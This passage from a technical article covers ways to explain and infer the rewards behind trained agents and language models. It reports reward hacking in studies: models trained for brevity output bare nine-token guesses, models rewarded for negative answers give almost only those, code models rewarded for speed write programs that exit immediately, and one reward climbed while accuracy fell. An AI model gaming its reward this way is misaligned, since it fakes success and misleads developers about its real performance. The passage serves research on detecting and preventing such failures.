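The sizes of the changes matter because trained agents are rarely exactly optimal. Just above A's threshold of 10.14, going right by mistake would lose almost no value, so a failure there would prove little. At 11, the mistake would reduce the value by 3.29, or about 8 per cent. Similarly, moving C to cell 2 makes left better by 2.87, whereas removing C makes it better by only 1.07.

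A match leaves the agent's exact switching point uncertain. If the agent goes right when A's reward is 9 and left when it is 11, the switching point could be anywhere in between. The agent in the second column would switch at 10.53, so a test at 10.3 would distinguish it from one that optimises the declared rewards, provided both agents were precise enough. No test of this kind can distinguish between sets of rewards that always lead to the same choices, such as the declared rewards and the same rewards doubled. A match in the corridor also doesn't show what the agent would do in a building with stairs.

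A mismatch may mean that the agent is pursuing a different goal, or that it is simply lost. To distinguish these cases, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal with how probable it is under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, while the path of an agent that got stuck had a 7 per cent probability. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

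Results from many runs are easier to compare as a single number. Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour as any function that assigns a number to a policy. For the corridor, the behaviour could be the average probability of going left from cell 3 over a fixed list of layouts with A above its threshold, minus the same average over layouts with A below it. An agent that optimises the declared reward scores 1, and one that always heads right scores 0. This number depends smoothly on the agent's parameters, so one could in principle trace it back to the training data that raised it. Rachum and colleagues propose this but have not done it.

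Abdel Sadek and colleagues came close to a full intervention test with their maps of one maze. They kept the walls and the agent's starting point fixed, put the cheese in each of 122 positions, and coloured each position by the reward the agent earned. An agent that had learned to go to the corner did well only when the cheese was near its usual route. With better training, agents did well with the cheese in more of the maze.

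### Language models with several reward components

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists rewards for suitable length, correct format, style and readability, which are added to the main reward for a good answer. We can treat each of these components as a reward source. Their received values are easy to estimate by sampling responses from the model and averaging each component's score.

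The other methods are harder to apply to language models. When a language model only writes text, the transitions are trivial because each new token (a word or piece of a word) is added to the ones before it. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, so nobody can compute the optimal policy. If the language model also searches the web or talks to a person, we don't have a reliable model of the transitions either. In both cases, finding switching thresholds and running removal tests require either a simplified model of the problem or another training run.

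Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, use both. Their simplified model treats a whole response as one action and compares two ways of answering a maths problem when correctness and brevity each pay 1 point. A bare guess is always short and is correct with probability η. A worked solution is short and correct with probability η, and otherwise long and correct with probability ρ. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the expected rewards are:

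| | Correctness | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare guess | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Worked solution | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| Difference | −0.81 | +0.90 | +0.09 |

The last row is a reward difference explanation, which shows that brevity is the reason to guess. Li and colleagues prove that the average course of training leads to guessing from any starting point if η and ρ are below 1 and the rule for combining the two rewards treats them alike and still rewards the agent when it earns only one of them.

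Giving brevity a smaller weight w changes the totals to w + η for guessing and η + (1 − η)ρ + wη for working. The two are equal when w = ρ, so working has the higher total only when w is below the success rate ρ. A weight of 0.1 is low enough for a problem with ρ = 0.9 but not for a hard one with ρ = 0.05. The training method, GRPO, makes this worse. It scores each response relative to a group of responses to the same problem and divides by the group's standard deviation. If no response in the group is correct, this division cancels the weight.

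The experiments followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on maths problems and measured how often at least one of four attempts was correct. Training on correctness alone gave a success rate of 63.4 per cent, with responses averaging 310 tokens. Adding an equal reward for responses under 200 tokens reduced the success rate to 22.0 per cent and shortened responses to nine tokens, which was only enough for a template containing a guess.

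In another experiment, the second reward went to negative answers, which are correct for only about 5 per cent of the problems. The researchers tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on a smaller model. At every weight, the model ended up giving almost only negative answers, and lower weights only delayed this. A weight of 0.1 did not cause this on Qwen3-4B, so a weight that is safe for one model can be unsafe for another. Similarly, in programming tasks, models rewarded for very fast programs learned to write programs that exited immediately.

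The failure in Li and colleagues' experiments differs from the one in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that misgeneralises scores badly on its training reward in the new environment, while an agent with a badly specified reward scores well on it and still does the wrong thing. The list of reward components in Li and colleagues' experiments contained the explanation for the agent's behaviour, whereas knowing the reward source in CoinRun would have led an observer to the wrong prediction.

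Even here, the trained model differed from the optimal policy. A short, correct answer earns 2 points, so where such answers exist, the optimal policy gets half its value from correctness and half from brevity. The model's nine-token guesses earned about 1.2 points, with more than 80 per cent of that coming from brevity. Scoring the model's own responses by component reveals this difference, which an explanation of the optimal policy would miss.

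Li and colleagues' remedy is to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. A correct long answer gets a reward of 0.5, a correct short one gets 1, and everything else gets 0. With this reward, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1 per cent of the problems, with responses averaging 175 tokens. The reward is no longer a sum of correctness and brevity, but it still splits into two sources, 0.5 for a correct answer and another 0.5 for an answer that is both correct and short.

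Easy reward components have taken over less dramatically in other studies. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports that adding a reward for correct format raised the total mostly through the format score, which was soon close to its maximum. The score for whether the code worked hardly improved. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and also recommends making the other rewards conditional on correctness.

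Extra reward components can help. Verma also reports that a search agent trained only on answer accuracy collapsed, while one trained on several rewards did not. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* found that the additional rewards stabilised early training, when working code is rare. A developer who plots each component separately can at least see which one is raising the total.

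### Explaining the reward model is a different task

Often the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences to score responses. A full explanation then has to cover both why the reward model gives a response a high score and why the language model trained on those scores writes what it does.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) address the first in *RewardExplainer*. They train a language model to describe, in plain English, behaviours that could explain the difference between two responses' scores. They test each description by rewriting the responses. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower its score. They use descriptions that pass both tests as examples of good explanations for further training.

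After this training, between 38 and 48 per cent of the descriptions passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o, which had not had this training. But the trained explainers correctly predicted which response the reward model preferred 82 to 92 per cent of the time. A description can therefore predict the preferred response well even when changing the behaviour it names doesn't change the score as expected. Some failures may also come from the rewriting, since it is hard to change only one feature of a text.

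He and colleagues used the descriptions to find superficial features that raised the reward models' scores, and retrained the models to rely less on those features. This uses the explanations directly and requires no claim about any policy.

The same descriptions would be weak evidence about a language model trained on the scores. In the corridor, an explanation of the reward function would correctly include the 10 points for visiting cell 0, but an optimal agent starting in cell 3 never goes there. A reward model may likewise give high scores to a behaviour that the language model rarely tries, or that it gives up for something that scores higher. Training also often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which the reward model's scores don't reflect. Checking whether a high-scoring feature has affected the language model requires comparing its responses before and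 after training, or training it again with that preference removed.

### Inferring a language model's training reward

An outsider may have access to a language model but not to the reward used to train it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the reward from the model's outputs. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, then looked for a reward function that scored each trained model's outputs above those of the original model.

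The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, slightly better than the reward used in training. The method had therefore found a good measure of toxicity rather than the original reward with its mistakes. The comparisons also helped considerably, because they paired non-toxic outputs with toxic ones. An investigator who didn't already suspect that toxicity was the target would not have known to choose those pairs.

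Joselowitz and colleagues acknowledge that many reward functions fit the same outputs, as in the corridor. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) therefore estimates a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. A wide distribution means the evidence leaves the reward uncertain. The audit then checks how far the distribution can be trusted and whether the inferred reward is useful at the policy level.

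The width of the distribution measures uncertainty only among rewards that the auditor's chosen features can express. If an auditor examined Li and colleagues' nine-token model using features for accuracy and politeness but not length, the distribution could be narrow and still omit length, the component that had shaped almost every response.
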